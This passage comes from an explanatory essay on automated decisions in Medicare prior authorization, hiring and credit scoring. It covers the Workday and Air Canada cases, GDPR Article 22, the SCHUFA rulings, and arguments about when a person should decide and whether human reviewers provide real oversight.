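Lawmakers have mostly responded by requiring a human decision. CMS's *Medicare Program; Implementation of Prior Authorization for Select Services* (2025) notes that federal rules require a physician or another qualified professional to review any refusal of care as medically unnecessary before a Medicare Advantage plan issues it. Mondaq's *WISeR Under Scrutiny* describes a 2024 federal rule against basing such a refusal solely on AI, and a growing number of state laws with similar aims. Since January 2025, California has allowed only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional to refuse care as medically unnecessary.

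There is little evidence on whether these laws change how many patients get the care they need. WISeR has required a clinician's review from the start, and Virtix still refused more requests than it approved, but nobody knows how many it would have refused without the requirement. The requirement does make refusals more expensive than approvals, which slightly offsets the company's incentive to refuse. It also lets the patient's doctor challenge a person's reasons for refusing.

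But the clinician works for the company that gains from the refusal, and the software influences which cases she reviews. Cohere Health, the company for Texas, says its technology is "never used to deny care but rather to automate approvals", according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare*. Officials and the company estimated that only 62% of requests in Texas were approved at the first attempt. Both statements can be true if the software approves the clear cases and passes the rest to a clinician, who may treat the lack of an approval as a recommendation to refuse. The earlier evidence on judges and doctors gives no reason to expect that she would correct the software's mistakes. CMS could test this by giving independent clinicians a random sample of requests without telling them what the software or the first reviewer had decided.

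### The same software for different clients

Such a system can serve different purposes at the same accuracy. Suppose a program estimates a 60% chance that a patient needs a $10,000 treatment, and its estimates are equally reliable for every user. A payer that considers a wrongful refusal as bad as wasting $10,000 should approve any request with a chance above 50%, including this one. If it considers a wrongful refusal only a quarter as bad, the threshold rises to 80% and it should refuse this patient. A company that counts only its own fee has no reason to approve at any percentage unless it expects to lose the appeal or pay a penalty.

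A hospital could buy the same program to find gaps in a patient's records before it sends a request. A patients' organisation could use it to find refusals worth appealing, while an insurer could use it to find patients unlikely to win an appeal. Subsidiaries of UnitedHealth have filed patents for technology that could write requests and appeals for a patient's doctor, and could approve or refuse those requests and review the appeals for an insurer, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *New Report*. The patents do not show that anyone uses the technology.

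## Hiring: the recruiter's choice and who answers for it

Medicare has written rules about which patients qualify for a treatment, but employers rarely have a comparable definition of the best applicant for a job. A recruiter choosing on the employer's behalf may look for someone who is skilled, likely to stay or pleasant to work with. Software that takes over part of the recruiter's work needs a measurable outcome, such as how long past workers stayed, and that measure largely determines which applicants it favours.

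### Which parts of hiring employers automate

Software can choose who sees a job advertisement, screen out applicants, conduct interviews, rank candidates and send rejections. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2024) reports that employers mostly use predictive tools to decide whom to interview, and that algorithms rarely make the final choice. It cites a 2021 survey of employers in the United States, Britain and Germany in which 94% used some automated tool to filter or rank candidates. Small employers also use such tools when they advertise on sites like LinkedIn, which recommend applicants to them.

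In hiring, unlike under WISeR, software can reject people without anyone reviewing the refusal. If it rejects an applicant before anyone reads her application, that is an automated decision, even though the same software only supports the recruiter's choice among the remaining applicants. A recruiter may therefore choose everyone the employer hires but have no part in most of the rejections. Strydom (2026), in *When AI Screens People Out, It Is Making a Decision*, points out that a manager who approves a shortlist never sees the names missing from it.

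Employers say they want to find qualified people efficiently and fill vacancies faster, according to Li and colleagues. A recruiter may have thousands of applications for a handful of jobs and can give them only limited attention, so software has a low standard to beat. One study of hiring for software engineering jobs found that recruiters spent a median of 31 seconds on each résumé, and in another study a recruiter at an elite firm said she loved anyone who played squash.

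### Managers who overrule a hiring test

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms filling the same kind of low-skilled service job, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The firms adopted an online test of skills, personality and responses to workplace situations. The company that sold the test had compared earlier workers' answers with their later performance, and its algorithm rated each applicant green, yellow or red. Managers saw the rating but could hire whomever they preferred.

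Different locations adopted the test at different times, so the researchers could compare workers hired with and without it. Those hired with it stayed about 25% longer. The researchers then asked whether managers improved on the ratings by overruling them. They counted an exception each time a manager hired someone over an applicant with a better rating, and divided each manager's total by the largest number of exceptions she could have made.

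Suppose a manager has ten green and ten yellow applicants for five jobs. If she hires four greens and one yellow, she has made six exceptions, one for each green she passed over for the yellow. The most she could have made is 50, by hiring five yellows, so her exception rate is 12%. The average rate in the study, which covered 445 managers and about 91,000 hires after the test was introduced, was 22%.

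Managers who made more exceptions ended up with worse workers. When a manager's exception rate was one standard deviation higher, or roughly ten percentage points, the people they hired stayed about 6% less time. If managers made exceptions only because they had learned something useful in an interview, more exceptions should have led to better hires, but biased or overconfident managers make exceptions too. In some cases a manager passed over a green applicant for a red one and then hired the green applicant in a later month. These green applicants stayed about 14% longer than the reds chosen ahead of them.

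A good hire here meant someone who stayed. The firms had reason to want this, because the median worker left after 99 days, several weeks of which were paid training. The testing company advertised its product as a way to reduce turnover. By this measure, a worker who left after three months for a better job was a bad hire, even though the move may have been good for her. Managers could also have been accepting shorter stays in exchange for faster workers, so the researchers checked output per hour for about 62,000 workers at six of the firms and found no sign that exceptions raised it.

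The result resembles the evidence on judges' overrides, but the study was not an experiment. It also had no record of job offers, so a yellow applicant hired after every green applicant had turned the job down would look like an exception. The pattern held in cases with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where this is less likely. The researchers warn that managers may have more useful information when hiring for skilled work or teamwork, and that limiting everyone's discretion would also restrict managers whose information is valuable.

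### Interviews by an AI voice

*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports an experiment in which an AI voice agent conducted some job interviews but human recruiters still made the hiring decisions. The partner firm, PSG Global Solutions, recruits customer service staff in the Philippines for large American and European companies. It received 70,884 applications, of which 67,056 were eligible and entered the experiment, according to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026). The researchers randomly assigned applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with the AI agent, or a choice between the two. The agent announced that it was an AI and followed the same interview guide as the recruiters. In every case, a recruiter reviewed the interview and a standardised test before deciding whether to make an offer.

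Of the applicants assigned to the AI, 9.73% received an offer, compared with 8.70% of those assigned to a person, though the company's recruiters had expected the AI to do worse. Applicants assigned to the AI were also 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to stay at least a month. Both increases are larger than the 12% increase in offers, so the extra offers do not seem to have gone to people who were less likely to stay.

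The transcripts suggest one reason, which is that AI interviews covered more of the required topics and drew out more of the kinds of exchange that predicted an offer in human interviews. Another reason may be how recruiters made their assessments, since they assessed their own interviews in one group and the AI's in the other. They gave the AI's applicants higher interview scores, mostly by rating fewer people low and more people medium, but gave those scores less weight and the language test more. The experiment therefore measures the effect of the whole arrangement, including how recruiters react to interviews they did not conduct.

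Applicants had mixed reactions. Of those offered a choice, 78% picked the AI, and they tended to have lower test scores than those who picked a person. In a survey, 3.3% of people interviewed by the AI reported gender discrimination, compared with 6.0% of those interviewed by a recruiter. But 5% of applicants ended the AI interview because they did not want to talk to a machine, and technical problems affected 7%. Recruiters also saved less time than it might seem, because they took about twice as long to review an AI interview, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*.

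The company defined a good hire as someone who started work and stayed for a month. This is weak evidence of how well she dealt with customers, although in a later version of the paper Jabarian and Henkel (2026) report no decline in the productivity of the people hired. Jabarian became an unpaid adviser to the company after the study ended. Jabarian and Henkel state that the company had no role in the analysis.

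An automated interview can also select people before anyone evaluates an answer. *Better Together* (2025) tested AI interviews on real vacancies. All 4,323 applicants were invited to an interview lasting 30 to 40 minutes, and 1,108 completed it. Finishing may reflect interest in the job, but it may also reflect having a free half-hour and a quiet room, which an employer probably didn't mean to require.

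### Screening for unfamiliar candidates

Both of those studies measured success by what happened to the people an employer hired. A screening algorithm learns from the same kind of record, so it has the most data on the kinds of people the employer has already hired. Li and colleagues built one that also looks for applicants the employer knows little about.

Suppose a model estimates that Carla has a 20% chance of being a successful candidate and Dev an 18% chance. The firm has interviewed hundreds of people with backgrounds like Carla's, so her true chance probably lies between 18% and 22%. It has interviewed very few like Dev, whose chance could be anywhere from 8% to 28%. A standard algorithm picks Carla because her estimate is higher. An exploring algorithm ranks people by the top of their range, so it picks Dev. If he and others like him do badly, their range narrows and the algorithm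 stops choosing them. If they do well, the firm has found good candidates it would otherwise have kept rejecting.

The researchers tested both kinds of algorithm on past applications to a Fortune 500 firm for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. The algorithms chose whom to interview, and the researchers counted a choice as successful if the applicant would then receive and accept an offer.

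| Who chooses the interviewees | Interviewees who would be hired | Interviewees who are Black or Hispanic |
|---|---|---|
| The firm's recruiters | 10% | 9.4% |
| Standard algorithm | 32% | 4.2% |
| Exploring algorithm | 27% | 24.3% |

The standard algorithm selected candidates with a higher success rate than those the recruiters chose, but it more than halved the share of interviewees who were Black or Hispanic. The exploring algorithm's success rate was five percentage points lower than the standard algorithm's, but it selected far more Black and Hispanic candidates for interview, without any instruction to seek diversity. Both algorithms raised the share of women.

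The selective labels problem from the bail studies applies here, because the firm never interviewed many of the people the algorithms preferred. Li and colleagues estimated how those people would have done from similar applicants whom the firm did interview. This estimate is more reliable than it would be for bail, since recruiters at this stage saw little beyond the résumé and had not met the applicant. The firm also assigned résumés to screeners at random, and the people strict screeners chose did no better than those lenient screeners chose. If screeners had been spotting talent that the data missed, the strict ones' choices should have done better.

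The researchers chose a measure of success that depended on the judgements of the firm's interviewers. A candidate the interviewers would unfairly reject counts as a poor one, so an algorithm can score well by predicting their prejudices. The researchers also had data on performance ratings and promotions for a small group of workers. Their algorithms' scores matched these outcomes better than those of a model that imitated the recruiters. This is encouraging, but it covers only people the firm had already hired.

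### Bias and repeated rejection

The best-known failure of automated screening is Amazon's résumé tool, which reproduced bias in the past data it was trained on. It marked applicants down when the word "women" appeared, as in "captain of a women's team". Removing such words would not solve the problem if other details, such as career gaps, also indicate an applicant's gender.

An audit that measures only overall averages can miss bias. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* describes a 2026 audit by Galdón-Clavell of a public employment service that matched people to vacancies in seven partly automated stages. The audit covered about 497,000 pairings of candidates and vacancies between 2017 and 2022. Overall the groups fared equally, but the audit found disparities by salary, by age and for people who belonged to more than one group.

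For example, suppose 200 older and 200 younger people apply for jobs, with half of each group applying for well-paid jobs and half for badly paid ones. The system shortlists 10 older applicants for well-paid jobs and 30 for badly paid ones, but 20 younger applicants for each type of job. Both groups have an overall success rate of 20%, so someone who checks only the totals would find nothing wrong, yet an older applicant for a well-paid job is half as likely to be shortlisted as a younger one.

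Employers who buy from the same vendor may all reject the same people, a pattern researchers call algorithmic monoculture. Suppose each of ten employers wrongly rejects 20% of suitable applicants. If they err independently, the chance that all ten reject a given suitable person is about one in ten million. If they share one tool that scores her the same everywhere, the chance is one in five. Each employer's error rate is the same in both cases, so none could detect the difference from its own results, but with the shared tool the wrongful rejections all fall on the same fifth of suitable applicants.

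Real employers fall between these extremes. They use a vendor's software to screen for different things, and human recruiters share prejudices too. A person rejected a hundred times may have been screened by the same algorithm each time, or may be looking for work in a crowded field, and she can't tell which.

### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has disabilities, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used software from Workday, a large supplier of personnel systems. All of them rejected him. In 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability. Workday processed almost a million applications a day in 2024, according to The Spokesman-Review's *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims*, although some of its clients do not use the AI tools.

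Workday responds that its customers keep full control of hiring decisions, and that its tools assess only qualifications and do not use or identify traits such as race. On that account, the software is decision support. Mobley's complaint describes something closer to automated decision-making, in which the software rejects people at the screening stage. Both descriptions could be accurate for different employers, depending on how they set up the product.

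In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court in San Francisco, dismissed Mobley's claim that Workday had discriminated on purpose. She let him pursue a claim of disparate impact, which covers practices that disadvantage a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it. She also rejected his argument that Workday was an employment agency, but accepted that it could be liable as the employers' agent. Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024) explains that a supplier can be an agent when an employer delegates to it a function the employer would traditionally perform, such as rejecting candidates. Supplying a spreadsheet that sorts applicants does not make a company an agent, because nobody has delegated responsibility to it. Mobley alleges that Workday's tools do more than sort, because they recommend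 some applicants and reject others.

In May 2025 the judge gave preliminary permission for other applicants aged 40 or over to join the age claim. Workday had objected that there was no common practice to challenge, since each employer decides whether to use the AI features. The judge replied that the proposed group included only people employers had assessed with those features, as Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) reports. Workday can ask her to reconsider once both sides have exchanged evidence, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*.

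Workday then argued that the federal law on age discrimination does not protect job applicants from disparate impact, as two federal appeals courts had held. Lin disagreed in March 2026, according to HR Dive (2026), and in July she refused to let Workday take the point to an appeals court before the case ended. A higher court could still overturn her ruling.

The ruling of 22 June 2026 allowed claims under California's discrimination law, because the plaintiffs allege that Workday designs and runs the tools from its headquarters there. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that Workday wanted its liability to depend on its customers' liability. The judge held instead that under California law an agent answers directly for its own part in the conduct. She also allowed one plaintiff, a cancer survivor with asthma,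 to argue that the software can infer illness from signs such as medical leave. She dismissed another plaintiff's claim of discrimination against Asian Americans, and struck out a theory that Workday was liable as an employer because it used the same procedures to hire its own staff. Both went beyond the changes to the complaint that she had permitted.

Under these rulings, a software supplier can face such a claim in this court. The judge assumed the plaintiffs' account was true when deciding whether the claims could proceed, so she has not decided whether Workday's tools put older, Black or disabled applicants at a disadvantage, or how much employers relied on them. Those answers will depend on evidence about what the software did with people's applications. Even if Workday is found liable, employers can also be liable for a discriminatory result, whether they built the tool or bought it.

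HR Dive reports that applicants suing another vendor, Eightfold AI, accuse it of compiling reports on them without their knowledge and ranking them by their likelihood of success. If that is right, they could not have corrected a mistake in a report because they did not know it existed.

### Air Canada's chatbot

Workday attributes the decision to people outside the company, while Air Canada tried to attribute one to its software. *Assigning Responsibility When AI Discriminates Against Job Applicants* (Montgomery, 2026) recounts how the airline's chatbot told a passenger that he could claim a reduced bereavement fare after booking, which the airline's policy did not allow. When he took the dispute to a tribunal in British Columbia, Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own statements. In 2024 the tribunal rejected this argument and held the airline responsible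 for the tools it offers its customers.

Montgomery regards the two defences as versions of the same move, in which an institution picks whichever account puts the decision outside its control. The comparison is a little unfair to Workday. The airline ran the chatbot, set the policy and dealt with the passenger, so nobody else could be responsible for the error. Workday supplies tools that other companies configure and use, and an employer may have overruled or ignored a recommendation. Under the Air Canada decision, a company cannot pass responsibility to its own software, but the decision doesn't cover how to divide responsibility between a company that makes software and one that uses it.

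### Whether anyone is responsible

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that learn create a responsibility gap. On his account, it is fair to hold someone responsible for what a machine does only if they know enough about how it will behave and have enough control over it. The maker of an ordinary machine usually meets both conditions. But if a machine changes its behaviour as it learns, its maker and user may be unable to predict what it will do, and it would then be unjust to blame either.

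A screening tool could fit this description. Suppose a vendor trains a model on a client's past hires, and it learns to reject people with a long gap in their careers, many of whom have been ill. No engineer wrote that rule, the employer cannot see how the model reaches its decisions, and the recruiter never hears of the applicants it rejected. In Robodebt, by contrast, the averaging rule was simple and officials had received advice that it might be unlawful.

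Critics of the argument reply that those involved still have plenty of knowledge and control. Anyone in the business knows that a model trained on past hiring can learn to discriminate, even though the vendor may not know that it will reject a particular applicant. The vendor can compare rejection rates between groups before selling the tool, and the employer can ask for the results before buying it. Montgomery argues that responsibility stays with whoever built the tool, chose its cut-offs and data, bought it or gained from it.

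The law can also make a company pay without first finding someone to blame. A disparate impact claim does not require that anyone intended the harm or even noticed it, so an injured person can still have someone to sue. This does not quite settle Matthias's question, which was when blame is fair. Suppose the vendor tests its model carefully, but the model penalises people who took leave for a disease so rare that no audit would include enough of them. Perhaps no one deserves blame, but it can still be right for the company that profits from the model to compensate them.

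Most of the failures in this section are more ordinary than that. Amazon's tool learned from past résumés, and a vendor can check its own records for differences by age. The more common difficulty is that a vendor, an employer and a recruiter share responsibility, and each can say that another is to blame. An applicant who has only a rejection email will struggle to find out which of them made the choice that excluded her.

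Responsibility can also end up with the wrong person. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for someone who takes the blame for the failure of a system they had little control over. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the person nearest the failure absorbs the blame, which protects the system and its designers.

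Suppose software sorts 600 applications and recommends 20, and a recruiter has an hour to approve the list. Checking all 600 would leave her six seconds for each. She approves the list, and a year later an auditor finds that the software rejected almost everyone over 50. The employer's records name her as the person who made the decision. Montgomery calls this "agency without authority" and cites a 2010 review that found that people, including experts, tend to defer to automated results. The doctor whose name appears on an AI-renewed prescription in Utah could be in a similar position, although the state has agreed not to discipline her for it.

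Elish's moral crumple zone and the responsibility gap call for different remedies. If nobody had enough knowledge or control, lawmakers can assign liability in advance, for instance to the vendor. If the recruiter is blamed for choices made above her, the employer has to give her the time, information and authority to refuse, or stop describing the decision as hers.

Some laws require a person's involvement, such as California's 2026 law against firing by AI alone. Such a law prevents dismissals in which no person takes part. Whether it does more depends on what the manager can find out about the software's recommendation and whether she can reject it without penalty. A dismissal is also easier to contest than a rejection at screening, because a dismissed worker knows who employed her and usually has some record of her work to set against the software's assessment. A rejected applicant has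 neither advantage, and in the United States she generally lacks anything like the European right to contest an automated decision. The European Union has postponed the AI Act's duties for hiring systems until December 2027.

Employers could learn more about their rejections without waiting for a court. Strydom recommends checking a sample of decisions weighted towards the people a system turned away, since a person will see those it selected anyway. An employer could also interview a few randomly chosen rejected applicants, without telling the interviewers which ones they are. If those applicants did as well as the people the software had recommended, the software would be adding little, and the employer would have evidence of this that no study of its existing staff could provide. The interviews would take up some of the time the software was supposed to save.

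## European data protection law: the right to a human decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data, has applied since 2018. It allows a job applicant rejected by software to object that no person made the decision, even if the software assessed her correctly. In the United States, an applicant who suspects that software rejected her generally has to show that it discriminated.

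The idea of a right to a human decision is forty years older than the GDPR. A French law of 1978 barred courts from basing a judgment of someone's conduct on an automated profile of their personality. In 1995 an EU directive gave people a similar protection against companies and public bodies, and neither law made an exception for systems that produced good judgments.

### What Article 22 forbids and allows

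The article gives a person "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for her or affects her to a similar degree. The regulation's preamble gives the examples of automatically refusing an online credit application and recruiting online without human intervention. The right does not cover decisions with minor effects, such as which shoes an online shop's software shows her.

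Because of the word "solely", a company might try to avoid the rule by having an employee click "approve". Guidance from the EU's data protection authorities rules out the simplest form of this by requiring that the employee have the authority and competence to change the result. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber's staff had played little more than a symbolic part in closing drivers' accounts over suspected fraud. A recruiter who has six seconds for each application might well fail the same test.

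The article has three exceptions. A company may automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, or if she has explicitly consented. EU or national law can also authorise automation, as long as that law protects her rights. Automated decisions may use sensitive data, such as data on health, religion or ethnic origin, only with her explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest.

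Under the contract and consent exceptions, software can make the first decision, but the person affected can ask for a human to intervene, give their own view and contest the decision. A lender that relies on the contract exception, for example, can let software refuse a loan if an employee will reconsider the refusal when the applicant complains. The right to a human decision is therefore a right to have a person reconsider what the software decided. People have to ask for this, and the evidence from Medicare suggests that few do.

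### When a credit score is the decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells lenders a score that estimates how likely someone is to repay. A lender turned down a woman known in the court papers as OQ after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked the agency what data it held and told it to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method but treated the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions, much as Workday says employers do.

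If SCHUFA was right, it did not owe OQ an explanation because it had not decided anything, and the lender could not give her one because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), closed this gap in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). It interpreted "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation of a probability. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's calculation was automated, and the German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". The CJEU therefore held that producing a score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it. It also described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which companies must obey whether or not anyone complains.

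The result depends on how lenders behave, and the CJEU relied on the German court's description of their behaviour (Verfassungsblog, 2023). Two banks might buy the same score. One refuses 98 of every 100 applicants below its cut-off, while loan officers at the other look into each case and lend to 40 of every 100. SCHUFA does the same calculation for both, but its score is the decision at the first bank and probably isn't at the second. The CJEU did not say what percentage of refusals makes a score the decision. It left the German court to establish whether the score had played a determining role in OQ's refusal and, if so, whether one of the exceptions applied (MediaLaws, *The Schufa ruling*). The German court already doubted that its national law authorised SCHUFA's scoring, since the law regulated the use of scores but not their creation.

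The same reasoning could apply outside credit. A European job applicant might argue that a vendor's ranking is itself the decision if employers almost never interview anyone below a certain rank. The American judge in Workday's case applied the law to the vendor on a different basis, by asking which of the employer's functions it had taken over.

In February 2025 the CJEU held that a person given such a score is entitled to an explanation, in a form they can understand, of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. Sending her a formula would not be enough. If the agency claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it has to show the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the agency's interest in secrecy against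 the customer's interest in an explanation.

The court suggested that an agency might explain how different data would have changed the result. For example, the agency could tell a customer that she scored 540, needed 600, and would have scored 615 without two unpaid bills from March. She could then check whether she had paid those bills, whereas she probably wouldn't know what to check if she were given a page of the weights used to calculate her score.

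### Looser rules in Britain and a dispute in Brussels

Britain kept its own copy of the GDPR when it left the EU. Under the old version, an organisation could automate a significant decision only under the same kind of exceptions as in the EU, according to *Rights related to automated decision making including profiling*, a guide from the ICO, the British data protection regulator. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 changed this. Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making* notes that Articles 22A to 22D have replaced Article 22 in Britain.

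The new articles keep strict limits on decisions that use sensitive data. For other decisions, an organisation can rely on almost any of the ordinary legal grounds for using personal data. It has to tell the person about the decision, let them respond and contest it, and provide human intervention if they ask. In the EU, a letting agency that screens tenants by software would need the tenant's consent, a law authorising the decision or a contractual necessity, while in Britain it could rely on its own legitimate interest and offer the tenant a review. The British law defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement", and lets ministers specify what counts as meaningful.

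In November 2025, the European Commission proposed loosening the EU's rule as part of the Digital Omnibus. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights organisations, objects that the proposal would turn a prohibition with exceptions into a permission with conditions. The proposal would also widen the exception for decisions necessary for a contract. Under the current rule, one can argue that a bank doesn't need to automate a loan decision if its clerks could assess the application by the next morning. Under the proposal, the bank could still call automation necessary.

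Member states resisted the weakening of Article 22. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* welcomed a draft of their first compromise, which dropped the change. The presidency of the Council, the body that represents national governments, then proposed a middle course in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a note from April. The article would remain a prohibition with limited exceptions, but the preamble would state that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if it could be taken without automation. A preamble guides courts but does not bind them as an article does, so companies could cite this statement without being certain that a court would follow it.

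National governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Negotiations on the final text can start only after the European Parliament adopts its own position, which it had not done when Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) appeared on 24 November.

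### Why a person should decide

These disputes are about when a person must be involved in a decision, and the value of that involvement is mostly taken for granted. Thomas Helbing's *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, a lawyer's guide, links Article 22 to human dignity and to the idea that nobody should become "the mere object of a machine decision". That idea needs to be argued for, particularly if the machine makes fewer mistakes than a person would.

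In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Joseph Weizenbaum, the American computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, argued that people should not let computers make judicial or psychiatric decisions. He accepted that computers might make such decisions, and might even get some right, but thought they would reach them on grounds that no human being should accept. He believed that judging a person depends on having grown up among people and shared their experience, which a computer has not done. He also gave the more cautious reason that nobody yet knew how to make a computer wise. Accuracy alone can't answer his objection to the grounds, though better computers could answer the point about wisdom.

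In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the American law professor Aziz Huq examined possible justifications for such a right: accuracy, people's interest in taking part and receiving reasons, the demand for individual treatment, and harm to others. He concluded that none of them supports a general right to a human decision, and proposed a right to a "well-calibrated" machine decision instead.

In statistics, a forecast is calibrated if about 30% of the borrowers it gives a 30% risk of default do default. This is a weak requirement by itself. If a tenth of all borrowers default, a program that gives every applicant a 10% risk is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help a lender tell applicants apart. Huq's use of the term also requires the system's design to meet standards of due process, privacy and equality.

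Rejecting his view can lead to many more wrong decisions. Suppose a housing agency decides 10,000 applications a year, and its officers get 800 wrong while software would get 500 wrong. If the agency keeps its officers, 300 more applicants a year get the wrong answer, so a defender of human decisions has to explain what applicants gain in return.

A right to a human decision might give applicants a hearing. Suppose an applicant fell behind with her rent because she spent three months in hospital, and she wants the agency to know. Older software may have had no field for this, but a current language model can read her letter. The letter must also be able to change the result. A human officer whose rules forbid considering hospital stays can listen to her but can't help her. She needs a procedure that can take unexpected facts into account, and a person is only one way to provide it.

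She may also want reasons from someone who is answerable for them. Software can sometimes explain a result more faithfully than an officer can explain a hunch, if the explanation matches the actual calculation. But if she asks why old arrears count against her for six years, someone has to defend that choice and be able to change it, and the officer at the counter usually can't do either. The answerable person therefore needs power over the policy, but need not decide each case.

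Mercy is harder to automate. An official shows mercy when she imposes less than the rules allow because of something about the person. A programmer could make the software waive a penalty for anyone recently bereaved, but the waiver would then be part of the rules, and every recently bereaved person would have a claim to it. Someone would still have to decide the cases that nobody foresaw when writing the rules. However, officials show mercy unevenly, and an applicant who reminds an official of her son may do better than one who doesn't. An agency could let software apply the rules, give a person the power to relax them, and record who benefits.

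The reason closest to Weizenbaum's concern is respect. A person who takes away someone's home can understand what it means to lose one, and has to take responsibility for doing it. No procedure can substitute for that, but a human decision-maker doesn't guarantee it either, since officials can ignore the person in front of them. Respect is a strong reason to keep a person in charge of criminal convictions, because a conviction expresses a community's blame and it is doubtful that software can blame anyone. It is a much weaker reason to have a person calculate a benefit or measure a driver's speed, and few drivers feel insulted when a camera does the latter.

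### What people find fair

Surveys and experiments show that people distinguish between decisions in this way. In *Understanding Perception of Algorithmic Decisions* (2018), Min Kyung Lee asked participants about management decisions and varied whether a person or an algorithm had made them. Participants thought the two equally fair for tasks such as scheduling, but thought the algorithm less fair for hiring and evaluating workers. *In AI We Trust?*, a Dutch survey from 2020 by Theo Araujo and colleagues, found that people often rated automated decisions at least as highly as those of human experts.

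In *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia had participants read about legal cases decided by a human or an AI judge. On average, participants thought the human judge was fairer. The gap shrank when the AI judge gave the parties a hearing or when its decisions were easier to interpret. The gap seemed to come more from doubts about the AI's accuracy and thoroughness than from a belief that the parties had been unable to speak.

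This supports Huq more than Weizenbaum, because a better machine might provide much of what people found lacking in machines. However, the participants were reading about strangers, and people may react differently when a decision affects them. In the Philippine hiring experiment, most applicants who had a choice picked the AI interviewer, but a human recruiter still made the decision.

People's impressions are also a poor test of whether a procedure is fair. A polite hearing may satisfy everyone who attends, even if hearings never change the outcome. An agency that wanted only to avoid complaints could hold hearings and ignore what people said.

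### Reviewers who cannot correct the system

A human reviewer can give the same false reassurance. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green studied 41 policies on government algorithms. Some restricted fully automated decisions, and others required officials to keep their discretion or make a meaningful contribution. Green argued that the evidence gives little reason to think people can do the job these policies assign them. The earlier evidence on judges and doctors is mixed at best. The policies may then do harm, because an agency can defend a faulty system by pointing to the official who checks it. That official becomes the moral crumple zone, taking the blame if something goes wrong.

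Article 22's protections apply only to decisions based solely on automated processing, so a company that adds a human reviewer may escape them. If the reviewer has real authority but rarely uses it, the person judged could lose the right to contest the decision and gain almost nothing in return. The SCHUFA ruling limits this tactic when one company produces a score and another follows it closely, but companies still have a reason to add reviewers for show.

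Green would shift attention from the individual reviewer to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm for a decision, an agency would have to justify using one at all. If it planned to rely on human oversight, it would need evidence that the oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the justification and decide whether to approve the system.

An agency could collect such evidence fairly cheaply by planting decisions it knows are wrong in a reviewer's ordinary work. If she reverses one decision in 100, the software may be excellent or she may not be checking. If she also misses 18 of 20 planted errors, the agency knows that her approval gives little assurance that a decision is correct.

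Green's proposal depends on honest institutions. In Robodebt, officials misled the people who were supposed to check the scheme, and the public would probably have been no better informed if asked to approve it. But a requirement to publish the method and test it on real cases before launch would have made the deception much harder. It would also have placed the burden on the department before it sent any letters, whereas a right to human review places it on each recipient afterwards.

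### Judges and drafting software

Courts are a difficult case for anyone who thinks a fair procedure is enough. A judge hears both sides, gives public reasons, can sometimes show mercy, and speaks for the community when she convicts. But she is also slow and expensive, and a claimant may wait a year for a decision about a few hundred euros.

In 2019 several news outlets reported that Estonia was building a "robot judge" for small claims. The justice ministry later denied this and said it had the more modest aim of automating procedural steps. The local court in Frankfurt receives thousands of similar claims from passengers on delayed flights. It has tested a program called Frauke, which picks out the relevant facts from the documents and suggests passages from earlier judgments. The judge decides the claim and chooses the text.

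Taiwan's judicial authorities went further in 2023 with a system to draft judgments in criminal cases, beginning with drink-driving and handing over bank accounts to fraudsters. Judges were to edit the drafts, but the authorities postponed the launch after critics objected.

All three are decision support, but at different points. Frauke's passages come from judgments that judges have already written about almost identical disputes. A generated draft supplies new reasons for a particular defendant's punishment, and writing the reasons is part of how a judge tests her conclusion. She may be inclined to convict, try to explain why, and find that the evidence doesn't support a conviction. If she reads a fluent draft first, she has to notice the gap in an argument she didn't write.

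Sir Geoffrey Vos, who became head of civil justice in England and Wales in 2021, has suggested that machines could take some of the more mechanical decisions themselves. Flight compensation looks like a good candidate because European law sets fixed sums by distance. But an airline can avoid paying if extraordinary circumstances caused the delay, and someone then has to judge whether the airline did enough to prevent it. The court could automate claims where nobody disputes the facts and send the rest to a judge. Even then, somebody with legal authority would have to confirm that the program applies the correct rule, because a mechanical calculation can apply the wrong one, as Robodebt's division by 26 did.

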